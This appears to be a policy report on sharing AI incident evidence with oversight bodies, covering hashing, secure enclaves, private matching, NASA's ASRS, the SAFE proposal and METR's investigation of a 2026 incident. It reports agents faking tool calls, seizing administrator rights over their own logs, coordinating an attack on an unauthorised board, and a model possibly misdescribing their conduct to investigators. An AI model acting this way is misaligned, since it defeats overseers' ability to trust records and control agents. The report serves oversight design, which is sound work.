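Evidence can be false even if its hash matches. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that agents deliberately faked tool calls in more than 7% of the transcripts it examined from that incident. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the agents' messages, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held them. Hashes made on 20 July would have matched the copy even if an agent had edited the messages the day before. METR thinks such edits unlikely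 but could not rule them out.

A matching hash doesn't show that the evidence is complete. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, and they had reviewed about 1,300 by the end. They could not have learned anything about the missing transcripts from hashes of the first set. In the example alert, the developer could commit to each of the 40 turns separately, then release 12 and later prove that the other 28 are unchanged. But the recipient couldn't tell from the hashes whether the user had a second account.

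### Secure computing environments

For supervised access, a specialist can read the file in a room at the developer's office, on a computer with no outside connection. Sometimes a program can read it instead. In a secure computing environment, a processor runs the program in a protected area that the server's operator isn't supposed to be able to inspect. The processor signs a hash of the program, so both sides can check that it is the one they agreed on.

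Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether the threshold of 0.80 is too high. Its program could check 10,000 conversations that human reviewers have already judged and report only how many of those judged dangerous scored below the threshold. Officials would get this count without reading any user's messages.

However, the developer still chooses which conversations to include, and a program that reported results for very small groups could expose individual users. The hardware is also open to attack. In October 2025, a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from protected environments on Intel and AMD processors, using physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. An attacker with these keys can make a fake environment look genuine. Since a developer has physical access to its own servers,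 a third party that both sides trust should host the machine.

### Private matching of suspect accounts

A user whom one developer bans can move to another, and neither company may want to give the other its list of suspects. Private matching lets them find the accounts they have in common:

1. Each company's software converts every email address on its list into a number, h, using the same public formula.
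2. The first company raises its numbers to a secret power, a, and the second raises its own to a secret power, b. They do this in a number system where undoing the step is impractical.
3. They exchange the results, and each applies its own secret power to what it receives.
4. An address on both lists now produces the same number, h^(ab), whichever company started. Numbers that don't match reveal no address.

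Google has used a related method since 2019 to warn people about stolen passwords without learning the passwords they type.

AI companies could test private matching through the Frontier Model Forum. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the forum to detect attempts to copy their models. A trial on users who seek weapons would be harder to judge, because a wrong match could send the police to an innocent person.

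Like the codes that link duplicate alerts, private matching finds only identical addresses. A dishonest participant could add a journalist's address to its list to learn whether the other company suspects that person. An auditor could deter this by checking that each company had flagged every address on its list before the match. A match also adds less evidence than it seems to, because both companies' classifiers may have made the same mistake. Since OpenAI and Anthropic have not named the cryptography they found weaknesses in, companies that want their lists to stay secret for years should use a method designed to resist advances in breaking cryptography.

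### NASA as an intermediary

Developers may hesitate to give evidence to a regulator that can punish them. US pilots avoid this problem by reporting to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it handles a report:

1. Staff stamp the report with the date and time. Two analysts read it within five working days, and staff combine reports about the same event.
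2. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify the account.
3. NASA removes the identification strip, the part of the form with the reporter's name and address, and returns it as proof of filing.
4. After a quality check, the record enters a public database without identifying details, and NASA destroys the original.

NASA can therefore ask questions while it still knows who sent the report, and afterwards it has no name to reveal. NASA says the counterpart system for railways follows the same order. If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, analysts can warn an organisation able to fix it without identifying the reporter. By the end of 2023, NASA had sent 7,436 such warnings from almost 2.07 million reports, or about one for every 280.

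Removing names isn't enough, because the events described may still identify the pilot. NASA (2021) says de-identification must be done case by case and needs operational expertise, because analysts have to protect the reporter and third parties while keeping the safety content. Its analysts have at least ten years' experience in aviation. Serious cases are an exception. Under FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the rules, reports about crimes or accidents went to the authorities with the identities left in. An AI intermediary would need a similar exception for threats to life.

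An AI intermediary would find two features of ASRS hard to copy. ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, so it is hard to tell which pilot filed a given one. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so removing a developer's name from an account of a major break-in would do little to hide its identity. NASA can also destroy the original reports because it doesn't investigate crimes. An AI intermediary might have to return the evidence file to the developer under an agreement to preserve it, in case the police later need it.

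### The SAFE proposal

On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a system modelled partly on ASRS, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia had announced the alliance in July, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software, now runs it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft. SAFE would collect reports of incidents and near misses confidentially, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly, and publish advice and reusable tests.

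According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an AI system enters another organisation's system without authorisation, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects a problem. They would have to report even if the model believed it was in a simulation. Members would preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials.

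The draft also spreads disclosure over time. Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary factual report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

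| Feature | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | NASA, which has no power to punish | An exchange that participating organisations run |
| Who reports | Individuals, such as pilots and mechanics | Mainly organisations, and independent researchers |
| Role of government | Runs and pays for the system | Invited as "non-controlling observers" |
| Identity of the reporter | NASA removes it after any telephone call | De-identification is a design principle without a working procedure |
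| Lessons for the public | Open database and monthly newsletter | Advice and tests where appropriate |
| Protection from penalties | FAA waives some penalties | No formal safe harbour |

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official who once filed an ASRS report, objects to the lack of a public intermediary. He accepts that some details are too dangerous to publish but argues that the company involved should not decide alone what is safe. He would keep reports confidential and make lessons public, with narrow exceptions that someone can review. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary hub under a federal agency, probably NIST. A public hub could meet Accascina's objection, though companies might send it less if they feared that other agencies would use their reports.

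Agents in the Hugging Face incident managed to fake entries in their own records, which weakens an Nvidia executive's comparison of the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. The executive made the comparison because the software has visibility into everything the agent does. The comparison is also weaker because the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) relies on written accounts and telephone calls and excludes accidents.

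Participation is an even larger problem. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not members. Asked whether members would share information with rivals, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy said that success depended on the participants and pointed to how many there were. The number of participants suggests interest in joining, but it doesn't show that members are willing to share. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists SAFE as a request for comments, so there are no results to judge yet.

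### What METR could see

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is a detailed example of supervised access. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

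| Subject | What the investigators could use | What they could not see or examine |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about 26 June to 13 July | Earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's systems, and the quality of its safeguards and repairs |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with the agents' raw reasoning | Slightly less than 10% of the agents' activity on the board |
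| Messages | More than 70,000 messages and files from the main board | A small share that agents sent in other ways |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents | The main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted |
| Staff and systems | Conversations with nine researchers, and data that OpenAI supplied on request | OpenAI's systems directly, and its own report before publication |

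The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in public, to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR added a statement that, except where the report said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The marks and the statement let readers see roughly where information is missing, which they couldn't do if the redactions were unexplained.

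Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators could not read everything. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, although instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and describing the agents' conduct too charitably, and they could not rule out that it was deliberately deceiving them. A person can check 40 turns in an afternoon without a model's help, but in a large incident the outside reviewers should bring a model from another developer, if the confidentiality terms allow it.

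### Delay, cost and dependence on the developer

Releasing evidence in stages gives a developer several chances to stall, and it can waste investigators' time if the first batch is too small. METR revised its report substantially after the second and third visits, and it couldn't repeat some of its earlier experiments on the full set of transcripts. It published on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. Fixed deadlines would limit stalling, and a complete inventory of the evidence at the start would help the recipient ask for the right material first. But staging can speed up the first warning. OpenAI, for example, could have sent Australia a short notice about the Medicare breach before finishing its investigation.

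The cost of handling a report varies widely. NASA's *Supporting Statement* puts the contract cost of processing reports at about $3 million a year for each of its two systems. That is about $24 per report for the 126,000 expected in the aviation system, but $750 per report for the 4,000 in the railway system. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits on one incident, an amount few alerts could justify. METR proposes that companies log all such incidents and investigate only the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

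Dependence on the developer is the hardest problem to solve. OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and approved the text. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. In a comment on CircleID's article, reader Justin Philip Flores made a related point about ASRS. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft on radar whether or not the pilot files a report, but an AI overseer that relies on volunteered evidence has no comparable way to see what goes unreported.

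Independent records can reduce this dependence. Hugging Face said it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and METR's reading of the transcripts supported that date. Affected organisations can often provide such a check, but a private conversation about biology leaves no record on anyone else's server, so a regulator would need a legal power to inspect the developer's records.

### The assembled example alert

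Suppose the user in the example alert is in Ohio and has named a date four days away. The danger is immediate enough for the FBI to receive the user's identity at the first stage. The other recipients have less urgent tasks. The emergency exception doesn't cover foreign bodies, so the AI Office gets none of the user's words.

| Stage | Federal office for biological threats | FBI | AI Office | Other developers |
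|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice, at once | Case 0147, the belief that lives are in danger, the date and the state, with hashes of the evidence | The same, plus the user's name, email address and login records | A safeguard against biological misuse failed; hashes of the score and threshold | Nothing |
| 2. Summary, the same day | The five-fact description of the protocol, and the score band with its confirmation rate | Turns about the biological work with the model's replies, and a marker in place of the protocol | How the safeguard failed, the score band, and whether the internal detector agreed | After the developer blocks the jailbreak, a harmless test prompt that its own staff wrote |
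| 3. Supervised access, the next day | Two specialists read the protocol and learn the agent's name, but take away only their verdict | Investigators read the remaining turns if they need the context | A named official sees the score of 0.93 and the threshold of 0.80 | Nothing more |
| 4. Full transfer, with legal authority | Nothing, unless the specialists can't reach a verdict on site | Copies of the turns that a warrant covers, with the protocol in a separate restricted file | Documents that answer a formal request, without the user's words | Nothing more |

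The colleagues' names and the payment details normally stay out of every version. When the developer hands over the turns covered by the warrant, it also sends their random values, which an FBI analyst uses to check the turns against the hashes in the original notice. If turn 17 doesn't match, the FBI can ask the developer what changed and demand the original record.
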